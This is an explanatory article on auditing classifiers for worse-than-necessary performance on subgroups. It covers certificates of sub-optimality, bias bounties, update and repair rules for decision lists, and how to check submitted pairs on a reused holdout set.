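# Auditing a classifier for sub-optimal performance on subgroups: finding a group and a better model, and how hard the search is

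## When is a classifier doing worse on a group than it could?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as whether a patient will have a complication or whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Developers fit classifiers to past cases with known answers and usually judge them by the share of new cases they get wrong. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts adverse outcomes for patients. The model's error over all patients can be low even if it does poorly on older patients, patients from one clinic, or older patients from that clinic, and a different model of the same kind might be far more accurate on one of these groups.

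Auditing a classifier for sub-optimal performance on subgroups means looking for a group of inputs and a second model that makes fewer errors on that group than the classifier does. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, call such a pair a certificate of sub-optimality. What an auditor can learn from such a pair depends on how well any model could do, so the definitions start with the best achievable performance.

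### Error, groups and the best possible model

Each case has features x (for example, a patient's age, blood pressure and clinic) and a true label y. The data distribution, D, describes how often each combination of features and label occurs in the population. A loss function gives each prediction a number between 0 and 1, based on the true label, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The average loss of a classifier f is written L(f). Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L(f) is the classifier's error rate.

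A group is a rule g that assigns yes or no to every input, and its members are the inputs assigned yes. Groups need not be demographic, and they may overlap. A 70-year-old woman at the northern clinic belongs to the groups of over-65s, women and the clinic's patients, and to every intersection of these. L(f, g) is the average loss of f on the members of g. A high error rate on a small group has little effect on the overall error rate. For example, a model that errs on 40% of a group making up 5% of the population, and on 4% of everyone else, has an overall error rate of 5.8%.

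The Bayes optimal model gives, at each input, the label with the lowest expected loss for cases with those features. Under the zero-one loss, this is the more common label. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule predicts whichever sex is more common at each number of rings, which in the book's data is male up to eight rings and female from nine. No rule that uses only the rings makes fewer mistakes, but this one still makes many, because the two sexes are nearly equally common at most ring counts. The rule is the best only for the features it uses, so if shell length were also measured, there would be a different best rule, perhaps with a lower error.

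Globus-Harris and colleagues give a short proof that a model is Bayes optimal exactly when no other model has a lower loss on any group.

Let b be a Bayes optimal model, g any group and h any other model. For each input x in g, the label b(x) minimizes expected loss, so its expected loss is no higher than that of h(x). Averaging over g gives L(b, g) ≤ L(h, g).

Now suppose that f is not Bayes optimal. Let g be the set of inputs where f's label has a strictly higher expected loss than b's, and let h be b itself. Then h does better than f at every input in g, so L(h, g) < L(f, g), and the pair (g, h) exposes f. (Inputs that occur with probability zero do not count, since the labels there affect no average.)

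The second half of the proof would also work with the group of all inputs, since b has a lower loss than f overall. Groups are still useful because nobody has b. The competing models that people can build are often better than f on some inputs and worse on others, and we use a group to specify the inputs where such a model is better.

The averaging step requires a loss that is an average over individual cases, which Rothblum and Yona (2021) call a decomposable loss in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*. The false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that a classifier labels positive, is not decomposable, because the weight of one mistake depends on how many negatives the group contains. For a person who belongs to two groups, a "yes" may then be better for one group's score and a "no" for the other's. Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris showed that, for the average of the false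 positive and false negative rates, sometimes no single predictor can compete on every group at once. This conflict does not arise with plain error rates.

### High error and avoidable error

Suppose that f sorts photographs of faces into two classes and errs on 40% of the blurry ones. The blur has removed most of the information that separates the classes, so that among photographs with the same features as any given blurry one, 60% belong to one class and 40% to the other. Even the Bayes optimal model errs on 40% of the blurry photographs, so no model can reduce f's error rate on them. On another group, say sharp photographs taken in profile, f errs on only 10%, but some other model errs on 2%, which means that four in five of f's errors on that group were avoidable. An auditor who ranks groups by error rate will look at the blurry photographs first, even though f can improve only on the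 profile photographs.

This is why Globus-Harris and colleagues require an auditor to submit an improved model along with the group. Their example of a fundamentally hard group is images of partly covered faces in face recognition.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) make the same distinction formally in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by splitting a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the Bayes optimal model makes. Bias comes from using a kind of model that cannot fit the group well, and variance comes from which training cases the developer happened to have. Only bias and variance are faults of the model or its training.

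In practice we rarely know the noise. Chen and colleagues note that it is difficult to estimate when there are many features, and that without further assumptions about the data, no estimate has a guaranteed rate of convergence. Comparing f with a competing model h avoids this problem. Both models classify the same photographs, with the same irreducible uncertainty, so if h errs 8 percentage points less often, at least 8 points of f's error were avoidable, whatever the noise level.

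Better data can reduce the lowest achievable error on a group. A better camera would do this for the blurry photographs, and Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables when differences in noise explain the gap in error between two groups. Comparing two models on the existing features cannot show whether better features would reduce the error, or whether the sample is unrepresentative of the group. Globus-Harris and colleagues name both as limits of their framework.

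### Audits that compare error rates

A more familiar kind of audit compares a model's error rates across groups and treats a gap as the problem. The best-known example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph. MIT News reported that the error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8% in every program, while the rate for darker-skinned women exceeded 20% in one program and 34% in the other two.

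Taken alone, those figures leave open whether the photographs of darker-skinned women were harder to classify or the programs were worse than they needed to be. The follow-up study *Actionable Auditing* supplied the missing comparison. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, and on the same benchmark the error for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. A new version is a competing model, so most of the old error cannot have been a limit of the photographs. (The companies knew by then how the auditors had tested them, and some of the gain may not carry over to other pictures.)

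A gap in error rates between subgroups can exist without any fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that models which do as well as possible on every subgroup generally do not do equally well on all of them, because the data differ between subgroups. This holds even when the features predict the outcome in the same way in every subgroup. Suppose every patient at one clinic has features that make a complication 5% likely, and every patient at another has features that make it 40% likely. The best classifier predicts "no complication" for everyone and is wrong for 5% of patients at the first clinic and 40% at the second.

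Forcing the error rates to match would then do harm. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both unless it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the Bayes optimal model. In the photograph example, the rates can match only if the model also misclassifies 40% of the profile pictures. Rothblum and Yona warn that as the collection of groups grows richer, equalizing error across all of them may require trivial predictions or deliberately worse predictions for some groups.

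One can put a number on part of this cost. Take a yes-or-no decision with the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in two groups, a common formal standard of fairness. Let p be the share of positives in the whole population, p_a and p_b the shares in the two groups, and s the gap between the groups in how often the decision is "yes". *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a proof that the error is at least

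min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − s / |p_a − p_b|).

If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, s equals |p_a − p_b| times the difference between the true and false positive rates. A small s therefore means that the decision hardly separates positives from negatives. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size have a disease. If the rates of positive decisions differ by only 10 points, the error is at least 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. A perfect test would have a gap of 20 points, and the bound would be zero.

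Equal error rates can also hide sub-optimal performance on a group. If f has a 10% error rate on each of two groups, and 10% is the lowest achievable rate on the first but 2% is achievable on the second, f still passes an audit for equal error rates.

Comparing error rates is still useful. A person whom a program misclassifies is harmed whether or not a better program was possible, and a 40% error rate may be a good reason not to use the program on blurry photographs at all. A gap in error rates also suggests which groups to examine. But a gap alone does not show that the program could do better on a group, as a competing model with fewer errors on that group would.

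### Learning from a sample

So far we have assumed that D is known, but in practice people have only a sample from it. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces much of the vocabulary for learning from samples through the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's color and softness whether it will taste good.

The papayas tasted so far are the training data. Holdout data are further papayas that the newcomer tastes and records but uses only to test the finished rule. This separate test is needed because a rule could memorize every papaya in the training data and call all others bad. It would make no mistakes on the training data, but if half the island's papayas are tasty, it would be wrong about half of the new ones.

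Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data from a class of rules fixed in advance. For predicting whether a papaya is tasty, the class might be rectangles, which are rules that classify a papaya as tasty if its color lies between two given values and its softness lies between two others.

An oracle is a subroutine that is assumed to solve a stated problem, such as ERM over a given class. We can then measure the work a larger algorithm does by how many times it calls the oracle. Okoroafor explains that this approach is used because the classes of groups and models are usually exponentially large or infinite, so no algorithm can go through them one by one.

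The VC dimension measures the richness of a class of yes-or-no rules as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rectangles it is four. Given any five papayas, a rectangle that contains the ones with the lowest and highest color values and the lowest and highest softness also contains the remaining papaya, so no rectangle can include those four and leave out the fifth. Estimating the error of every rule in a class of dimension d to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of drawing a misleading sample, takes a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², so richer classes need more data, and halving ε quadruples the amount needed.

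Two papayas of the same color and softness may still taste different, so there may be no rectangle that classifies every papaya correctly. Agnostic learning allows for this by requiring only a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. It is closely related to the search for certificates, but it targets the overall average error. Rothblum and Yona give an example with two groups, S and T, and classifiers that draw a straight boundary through the data. Each group has a boundary that classifies it almost perfectly but does badly on the other group. If S is small, the boundary for T can meet the agnostic requirement, even though the boundary for S shows that a classifier could do much better on S. Multi-group learning is the more demanding task of training one predictor that, on every group in a class G, does nearly as well as the best model in a class H for that group.

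An auditor who wants to use such evidence against a real classifier needs to know how to check a proposed pair, how to find one, and how hard finding one is for any algorithm. Checking a pair may depend on only a few mistakes, since a group that makes up 1% of a holdout set of 10,000 photographs has 100 members, and reducing its error rate from 10% to 2% means making two mistakes instead of ten. Finding a pair may involve searching many groups. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group may require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion ways to define a group, and each group may have a different best competing model. The proof above guarantees that a pair exists whenever f is not Bayes optimal, but its competing model is the Bayes optimal one, which the auditor does not have.

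## What does a certificate prove, and how does it repair the model?

A certificate of sub-optimality can show a model that halves the error on half the population, or one that only corrects the labels of three people. Globus-Harris and colleagues distinguish such cases by the size of the group and the improvement on it. A pair (g, h) is a (μ, Δ)-certificate for f if g contains at least a share μ of the population and h lowers the average loss on g by at least Δ, so that L(f, g) − L(h, g) ≥ Δ.

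Multiplying the two numbers gives the gain of the pair. If μ(g) is the exact share of the population in g, then

gain(g, h) = μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)).

Suppose group g contains 10% of people, and f errs on 30% of the group while h errs on 10%. Out of every 1,000 people, 100 belong to g, and h makes 20 fewer mistakes on them than f does (10 instead of 30). The gain over all 1,000 people is 20/1,000 = 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

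### Approximate optimality

Nobody can try every group with every model, so a claim that f is nearly optimal has to refer to some collection C of pairs. Globus-Harris and colleagues call f ε-optimal with respect to C if every pair (g, h) in C satisfies

L(f, g) ≤ L(h, g) + ε/μ(g).

The classifier f is ε-optimal exactly when no pair in C has a gain above ε. For any pair in C whose group g has positive probability, subtracting L(h, g) from both sides of the condition for ε-optimality and multiplying by μ(g) gives μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)) ≤ ε, where the left side is the gain. Both steps can be reversed because μ(g) is positive. So one pair with a gain above ε proves that f is not ε-optimal, and C contains such a pair whenever f is not ε-optimal.

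The algebra is short because the definition already allows f to be worse than h by up to ε/μ(g) on a group g, and this allowance is the debatable part. With ε at 0.01, f may be up to 2 points worse than h on a group that makes up half the population, and up to 10 points worse on a group that makes up a tenth. On a group of 1% or less, the definition allows any difference.

Small groups are discounted because their error rates are hard to estimate from a sample. A sample of 10,000 people contains about ten members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, too few to reliably distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 30%. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that any guarantee based on a finite sample needs some concession of this kind.

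This concession can hurt minorities. In one dataset of incomes in Oregon, 311 of 21,918 people are Black, or 1.4%. If the threshold is an overall gain of one percentage point, a competing model would have to cut the error on this group by about 70 points to count, or by about 7 points if the threshold is a tenth of a point.

Rothblum and Yona instead require f to be within a fixed tolerance of the best model on every group above a minimum size γ, and guarantee nothing for smaller groups. Limiting the gain also gives a guarantee of this form. Okoroafor notes that if the gain is at most ε, the excess error is at most ε/γ on every group of size γ or more. For example, limiting the gain to 0.001 keeps f within 2 percentage points of the best model on every group that makes up at least 5% of the population.

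The idea of judging a model by whether a better one exists for a group predates the certificate. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, define a rule as unfair to a group, relative to a family of rules, if another rule in the family does significantly better on that group. They call the better rule a witness of the unfairness. In their setting, cases arrive one at a time, and each group can propose a rule for its own members. If a lender's rule is fair in this sense, no group would be noticeably better off with its own lending agency.

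Rothblum and Yona generalized the definition and studied it for learning from a fixed sample. If C contains every pairing of a group in G with a model in H, ε-optimality with respect to C is their multi-group guarantee, apart from the treatment of small groups. They stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the choice of G and H. A developer who wanted to hide poor performance on a group could delete the features that define the group, or fill H with models that all perform poorly on it.

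### Using the competing model inside the group

A certificate also contains what is needed to improve f. The new model f′ uses h for members of the group and f for everyone else:

f′(x) = h(x) if x is in g, and f′(x) = f(x) otherwise.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, and Globus-Harris and colleagues arrived at this rule independently. Tosh and Hsu call the algorithm that applies it Prepend, while Globus-Harris and colleagues call it ListUpdate.

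The overall error falls by exactly the gain. The overall loss of f is a weighted average of its loss inside and outside the group:

L(f) = μ(g) × L(f, g) + (1 − μ(g)) × L(f, not g).

For f′, the first term becomes μ(g) × L(h, g), and the second stays the same because f′ and f agree outside the group. Subtracting gives L(f) − L(f′) = μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)). In the example above, suppose f errs on 5% of people outside the group. Its overall error is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. The overall error of f′ is 2 points lower, at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5%. Errors that h makes outside the group don't affect this result, because f′ never uses h there.

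Students at the University of Pennsylvania applied the rule to census data in a class exercise that Globus-Harris and colleagues describe. One team started from a model with an overall error of 27.96%. Its first pair covered men, who made up 52.38% of the data, and lowered their error by 11.33 points. Multiplying the two figures gives 5.93 points, which is how much the overall error fell, to 22.03%. The team's last pair lowered the error on its group by 24 points, from 56% to 32%, but the group held only 0.09% of the data, so the overall error fell only from 16.70% to 16.68%.

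Since f′ is itself a model, its loss cannot be lower than that of the Bayes optimal model b, so by the identity the gain of any pair is at most L(f) − L(b). A pair with a gain of 2 points therefore proves that the overall error of f is at least 2 points above the lowest achievable, even if the auditor doesn't know what that lowest error is. The bound is tight because pairing b with the group of all inputs gives a gain of exactly L(f) − L(b).

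### Limits on the number of updates and on payments

After each update, people can search for a certificate against the new model. If every accepted pair has a gain of at least ε, each update lowers the overall loss by at least ε. The loss starts at L(f₀), where f₀ is the original model, and cannot go below zero, so there can be at most L(f₀)/ε updates. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so this is at most 1/ε. For example, a model with an error of 7.5% can have at most seven updates that each gain at least one percentage point. If 5 of those 7.5 points are noise, which no update can remove, it can have at most two.

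Tosh and Hsu use the same argument to show that Prepend stops. Given a fixed class of groups G and a fixed class of models H, Prepend repeatedly searches for a group in G on which some model in H beats the current model by more than a set margin. When it finds no such pair, it returns the current model. On the training data, that model is nearly as good on every group in G as the best model in H for that group.

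Globus-Harris and colleagues proposed a more open process, the bias bounty, in which an organization pays outsiders to find faults in its model. Anyone may submit a group and a model that does better on it, and the organization checks the pair on holdout data. If it pays in proportion to the reduction in overall loss, it can bound its total bill in advance. Successive updates reduce the loss by L(f₀) − L(f₁), L(f₁) − L(f₂) and so on, and these reductions add up to at most L(f₀). At $10,000 per percentage point, the bounties for a model with an error of 7.5% total at most $75,000, however many people take part.

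This payment rule is also hard to exploit. Splitting a group into separate parts and submitting each with the same competing model earns the same total as submitting the whole group. No one can damage the model and then be paid for fixing it, because the organization accepts only pairs that lower the overall error.

A drawback is that rewards shrink as the model improves. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Diversified Ensembling*, describe a competition among 46 student teams that earned points in proportion to how much they reduced the error. One team made the first seven updates to the shared model, which left later entrants less room to improve it. The organizers suggest raising the reward per unit of error reduction as the competition goes on. The total reward would still be at most the highest rate times the initial error.

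### How an update can hurt an earlier group

An update lowers the error on its own group and overall, but it can raise the error on a group that an earlier update fixed. For example, among 1,000 patients, 200 are over 65, 300 attend the northern clinic, and 100 are in both groups. The original model f₀ makes 150 mistakes. The first accepted pair covers the over-65s and produces f₁, and the next covers the northern clinic and produces f₂. The table shows how many mistakes each version makes, including a repaired version, f₃.

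| Patients | Number | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, other clinics | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Over 65, northern clinic | 100 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 65 or under, northern clinic | 200 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 65 or under, other clinics | 600 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All over-65s | 200 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| All northern clinic | 300 | 90 | 70 | 35 | 20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 110 | 75 | 60 |

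The clinic's competing model makes half as many mistakes on the clinic's patients as f₁ does, 35 instead of 70, so the pair has a gain of 3.5 points and the organization accepts it. The model is much better than f₁ for younger patients, but it raises the error rate on the over-65s from 10% to 17.5%.

Repairing the model on a new group can raise an old group's error only if the new group has members outside the old one. If the new group lies entirely inside the old one, the old group's error falls too, because the whole improvement takes place within it. If the groups do not overlap, the old group's error does not change. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) studies collections in which any two groups are either nested or disjoint, such as women, women over 65, and women over 65 in one state. Its algorithm builds a tree and works down from the broadest group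 to the narrowest, so a later group never has members both inside and outside an earlier one.

When groups overlap in other ways, knowing the size of each group and the error of each model on each group is not enough to choose a good order for the pairs at the start. Tosh and Hsu prove this by constructing two populations with the same two groups and the same two models, in which all of these sizes and errors are identical. Any fixed order of the pairs leaves some group, in one of the two populations, with an error at least 12.5 points higher than its best model's. The sizes and errors don't show how the models perform where the groups overlap.

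Prepend needs no special remedy when a later update hurts an earlier group, because it keeps searching until no pair in G and H beats the current model by more than the allowance. If the harm is large enough, the group and its old model form a new certificate, which the search will find. In a bias bounty, people may not think to resubmit the old group, so the organization has to do it.

### Repairing the damage

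Resubmitting the over-65s with their original competing model would work in the example, but not always. Suppose that before the clinic's update, somebody had submitted a pair for patients over 80 that cut the mistakes on the over-65s from 20 to 12. Resubmitting the original competing model would then raise the number of mistakes back to 20.

Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore use earlier versions of the whole model as competing models. After each accepted update, the program pairs every group accepted so far with every earlier version and tests these pairs as it tests pairs from outsiders. If a pair's gain is large enough, the program applies the usual update rule, which sends members of that group to the earlier version and leaves everyone else with the current one. It then repeats the tests on the repaired model, and releases the model only when no pair passes.

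In the example, f₁ makes 20 mistakes on the over-65s and f₂ makes 35, so the pair (over-65s, f₁) has a gain of 1.5 points against f₂. Applying it gives f₃, which brings the error on the over-65s back to 10%. The clinic's mistakes also fall, from 35 to 20. Since f₁ and f₂ differ only at the clinic, the repair removes mistakes only on older clinic patients, who belong to both groups.

A repair can also make another group worse off. Suppose a third group contains both younger and older clinic patients, and the clinic's update hurt the group's younger members and helped its older ones by the same amount. Returning the over-65s to f₁ removes the older members' gain, which leaves the group worse off overall than before the update. The program therefore tests all the pairs again after each repair.

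The process must still end, because each repair lowers the overall error and counts toward the same limit as other updates. With finite data, the test that Globus-Harris and colleagues use ensures only that accepted pairs have a gain of at least ε/2, so the limit is 2/ε updates. Each update leads to at most 4/ε² tests of earlier groups with earlier versions of the model, or 8/ε³ tests in total. If ε is 0.01, there are at most 200 updates and 8 million tests, and none of the tests requires training a new model.

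Repairs were common in practice. In New York employment data, Globus-Harris and colleagues added demographic groups one at a time, each with a decision tree fitted to that group alone. Repairs sent Black and Native American residents back to the version of the model produced by adding the pair for old people, which was more accurate for them than the trees fitted only to their own data. In the competition among student teams, some later pairs replaced the model for the entire population. Globus-Harris and colleagues report that all of these triggered repairs, because earlier submissions were still better on their own groups.

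### Storing the repaired model

Without repairs, the model is a decision list. For a new patient, the program checks the groups from newest to oldest and applies the competing model of the first group that contains the patient. If no group contains the patient, it applies f₀. The program may have to check many groups, but it runs only one model.

A repair node sends some patients to an earlier version of the entire list. Each version is the previous one with a new node in front, so every earlier version remains as the tail of the current list. The repair node only has to store a pointer to the start of that tail, which avoids copying the earlier version and possibly making the model very large. Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a pointer decision list.

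In the example, f₃ has three nodes in front of f₀:

1. If the patient is over 65, go to node 3.
2. If the patient attends the northern clinic, use the clinic's competing model.
3. If the patient is over 65, use the competing model for over-65s. Otherwise, use f₀.

A 70-year-old at the northern clinic goes from node 1 to node 3 and gets the model for over-65s. A 40-year-old at the same clinic goes from node 1 to node 2 and gets the clinic's model. Pointers only lead further down the list, so the program cannot loop. The list has at most 2/ε nodes.

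### What the repairs guarantee

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the choice of holdout data, every released version f_t and every group g_j accepted so far satisfy

L(f_t, g_j) ≤ (lowest loss of any earlier version on g_j) + ε/μ(g_j).

Suppose this failed for some earlier version. Then g_j paired with that version would have a gain of more than ε against f_t. But the program tested this pair before releasing f_t, and with high probability the test accepts every pair with a gain of ε or more, so the program would not have released f_t in that form.

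The comparison is with the best earlier version, not just the previous one, so small losses cannot add up over many updates. The allowance is the same as in the definition of ε-optimality, and it is again smaller for larger groups. With ε at one percentage point, the error on the over-65s, who are a fifth of the patients, can end up 5 points above its best earlier value. For a group that makes up 1% of the patients, the allowance is 100 points, which gives no protection.

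Groups that have not yet had a pair accepted are also unprotected. In the Oregon income data, the test error on Native residents rose significantly when pairs for young and middle-aged people were accepted, before anyone had submitted a pair for Native residents. An organization could reduce this risk by including the groups it cares about in the repair checks from the start. The proof does not depend on how a group was added, though more groups require more tests.

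### Why better performance on one group need not cost another

Research on fair machine learning often treats fairness as a constraint. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) describes how developers look for the most accurate model whose error rates differ little between groups. Meeting this constraint can require doing worse on some groups, as in the example of the blurry and profile photographs.

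The price varies a great deal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports tests of methods that adjust a trained model to bring groups' rates of positive decisions closer together. In one evaluation the adjustment removed 96 to 97% of the gap for three kinds of model. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting and 14.8 points for logistic regression, but by only 1 point for a random forest. (These costs include the effect of a change in what the decisions were optimized for.)

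The certificate approach avoids such a conflict partly because it aims for the Bayes optimal model, which has the lowest possible error on every group at once. Moving toward that model therefore never requires making a group worse off. A requirement of equal error rates, however, would usually rule this model out.

A developer who wants only low error on every group may still have to trade one group's accuracy for another's if the model must come from a fixed class. In Rothblum and Yona's example of the groups S and T, the best straight boundary for each group does badly on the other, so any single straight boundary sacrifices accuracy on at least one of them. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that a limited class can force such a trade-off and notes that a richer class could reduce it. Globus-Harris and colleagues add that if a developer minimizes the error of the worst-off group within a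 fixed class, each additional group worsens the trade-off.

The update rule removes this restriction, because a list that uses one straight boundary for S and another for T need not itself be a straight boundary. The class of possible models grows with each accepted pair. One model can serve both S and T well even if they overlap and people in both groups can get only one prediction. If we keep adding pairs from G and H with gains above ε, we must stop after at most 1/ε updates, and the final model is ε-optimal for all of G and H. Such a model therefore exists for any choice of the two classes. The argument relies on a loss that averages over individual cases, so it does not apply to the mixtures of false positive and false negative rates for which Blum and Lykouris found an unavoidable conflict.

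*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) proposes that a fairness method should leave no group with a higher error than it had under the original model. Repairs approximately meet this standard for accepted groups, since the earlier versions they are compared against include f₀. They do nothing to equalize error rates. If somebody submits a pair for the group with the lowest error, the gap between that group and the others will grow, and someone who objects to the gap itself will find the new model worse.

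The larger model also needs each person's group membership whenever it makes a prediction. This is usually easy to get for groups defined by clinic or occupation, but Deng and Hsu point out that privacy or legal concerns can make protected attributes such as race unavailable at that stage. A certificate for a racial group can then still prove that the model is worse than it could be with that information, but the developer cannot use the pair directly to repair the model.

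## How can a proposed certificate be checked on limited data?

The gain of a pair depends on the whole population, but an organization can estimate it only from a holdout set. For a single pair, this just means estimating an average, but it becomes much harder when many people submit pairs and learn from the results.

### Checking one pair

Give each person in the holdout set a score. People outside the group g score 0, and people inside it score the loss of f minus the loss of h. Under the zero-one loss, a group member scores +1 if h corrects a mistake of f, −1 if h makes a mistake that f did not, and 0 if both models are right or both are wrong. The gain on the holdout set is the average score over all n people:

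(1/n) × Σ 1[xᵢ in g] × (ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)),

where ℓ is the loss on one case and 1[xᵢ in g] is 1 for group members and 0 for everyone else. This works because the gain is the group's share, (members/n), times the average improvement among its members, (sum of scores/members), and the number of members cancels.

The scores are independent and lie between −1 and 1, however small the group is. By a standard inequality, the average of n such scores misses its true value by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/2). Globus-Harris and colleagues set t to ε/4 and this probability to δ, which gives

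n ≥ 32 ln(2/δ)/ε².

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 32 × 3.69/0.0025, or about 47,000 examples. That many are enough to measure one pair's gain to within 1.25 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error.

The formula allows for the worst case, in which nearly every score is +1 or −1. Most real pairs produce mainly zeros, so a smaller sample can be informative. In the group of 100 people from a holdout set of 10,000, f makes ten mistakes and h makes two. If the models have no mistakes in common, h corrects ten and introduces two. If the models were equally good on this group, ten or more of these twelve differences would favor h only about 2% of the time. This is fair evidence that h is better on the group, although the gain over the whole holdout set is only 0.08 percentage points, far below a threshold such as 5 points.

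An organization can also check a long list of pairs if the list was complete before anyone used the holdout set. For U pairs, it allows each estimate a failure probability of δ/U, so the probability that any estimate fails is at most δ. The sample size becomes 32 ln(2U/δ)/ε². A million pairs need about 224,000 examples, less than five times as many as one pair.

### Why reusing the holdout set breaks the calculation

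In a bias bounty, people see whether a submission passed and use that result to design the next one, so later submissions depend on the holdout data. Submissions may also be arbitrarily complex. A group could be a list of particular people in the holdout set whom f misclassifies, and the competing model a table of their correct labels. This pair would have a large gain on the holdout set and almost none in the population. Submitters cannot see the holdout labels, but they learn a little about them from each result.

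Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the effect with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes with the strongest correlations in the training data. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be right about more than 50% of new cases, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set. Each check against the holdout set had shown the analyst the direction of a small chance correlation, and the vote combined 500 of them.

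The analyst needed only two rounds, one to check the attributes and one to test the finished classifier. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that one extra round can make the error on k questions depend on k instead of log k. Using new holdout data for every submission would avoid the problem, but a million submissions would need a million holdout sets.

### CertificateChecker

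Globus-Harris and colleagues reuse one holdout set but restrict what submitters can learn from it. Their procedure, CertificateChecker, works as follows:

1. Compute the pair's gain on the holdout set.
2. Reject the pair if this gain is below 3ε/4, and otherwise accept it. Tell the submitter only the decision.
3. Stop after 2/ε acceptances or U submissions, whichever comes first.

If every gain computed this way is within ε/4 of the true gain, then every accepted pair has a true gain of at least ε/2, and every rejected pair has a true gain of at most ε. A pair whose true gain is between ε/2 and ε may be accepted or rejected. With ε at 0.05, the threshold is 3.75 points, and an accepted pair has a true gain of at least 2.5 points.

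The limit on acceptances does not cause good pairs to be rejected, because at most 2/ε updates can each lower the overall loss by at least ε/2.

We still have to prove that all the computed gains are accurate, even though submitters adapt to the answers. We can treat the submitters as following a strategy that determines the next submission from the answers so far, with any random choices made at the start. The current model f also depends on the holdout data only through these answers, since anyone who knows the submissions and the answers can reconstruct it. So before looking at the data, we can list every possible sequence of answers and every submission it would lead to. The calculation for pairs fixed in advance then applies to the whole list.

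The limit on acceptances greatly shortens the list. Without it, U yes-or-no answers could form 2^U sequences, and the sample size would have to grow in proportion to U. With the limit, there are at most 2/ε acceptances, and their positions determine the sequence, so there are at most U^(2/ε) sequences. For a million submissions and ε = 0.05, this bound is 10^240 instead of about 10^301,030. Each sequence leads to at most U submissions, so the list has at most U^(2/ε + 1) entries. The required sample size depends on the logarithm of this number, (2/ε + 1) ln U, so it grows only logarithmically with U.

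Globus-Harris and colleagues simplify the result to

n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ)/ε³.

(The paper prints δ′, its symbol for the failure probability of a single estimate, where the formula needs δ, the failure probability of the whole process.)

For a million submissions, with ε and δ at 0.05, the bound is 65 × 17.5/0.000125, or about 9.1 million examples. For a billion submissions, it is 12.7 million. The repairs that protect earlier groups add at most 64,000 tests, which raises the bound for a million submissions by about 32,000 examples. If we count the possible sequences exactly instead of rounding up, the bound is still nearly 6 million.

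Acceptances account for most of the examples required. Suppose the organization instead switched to a new holdout set after each acceptance. Until the first acceptance, every answer is a rejection, so the strategy can lead to only U different submissions, and about 270,000 examples are enough to check them all. Forty such sets contain about 11 million examples, so the number the proof requires for a reused set is not much smaller.

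### What the guarantee is worth on real data

Holdout sets often contain at most tens of thousands of examples, and the whole Oregon income dataset is no larger than that. With 50,000 holdout examples and a million submissions, the formula gives a guarantee only when ε is at least about 0.28. At that ε, CertificateChecker accepts only pairs with a measured gain of at least 21 points. A model with an overall error of 7.5% has no pair with a true gain above 7.5 points, so CertificateChecker would reject nearly every useful certificate.

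The organization could still run the procedure with ε at 0.05, but the theorem would not cover its decisions. Those decisions could still be right, because the proof allows for submitters who use every answer to extract the holdout data. People who are trying to improve the model may overfit much less, though the theorem does not quantify the difference.

A safeguard that needs fewer examples is to set aside some data until the bounty ends. By then the accepted pairs and the versions of the model they were meant to improve are fixed. Checking 40 pairs at the same settings takes about 94,000 new examples, and checking only whether the final model beats the original takes 47,000. The organizers of the University of Pennsylvania class exercise did not use CertificateChecker's protections, but an organization that pays for certificates has more reason to worry about overfitting.

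### Adding noise to the answers

Dwork and colleagues also proposed Thresholdout, a method that adds random noise. It relies on differential privacy, which means that replacing any one case in the data barely changes the probability of any output. People who see only these outputs learn too little about individual holdout cases to overfit to them.

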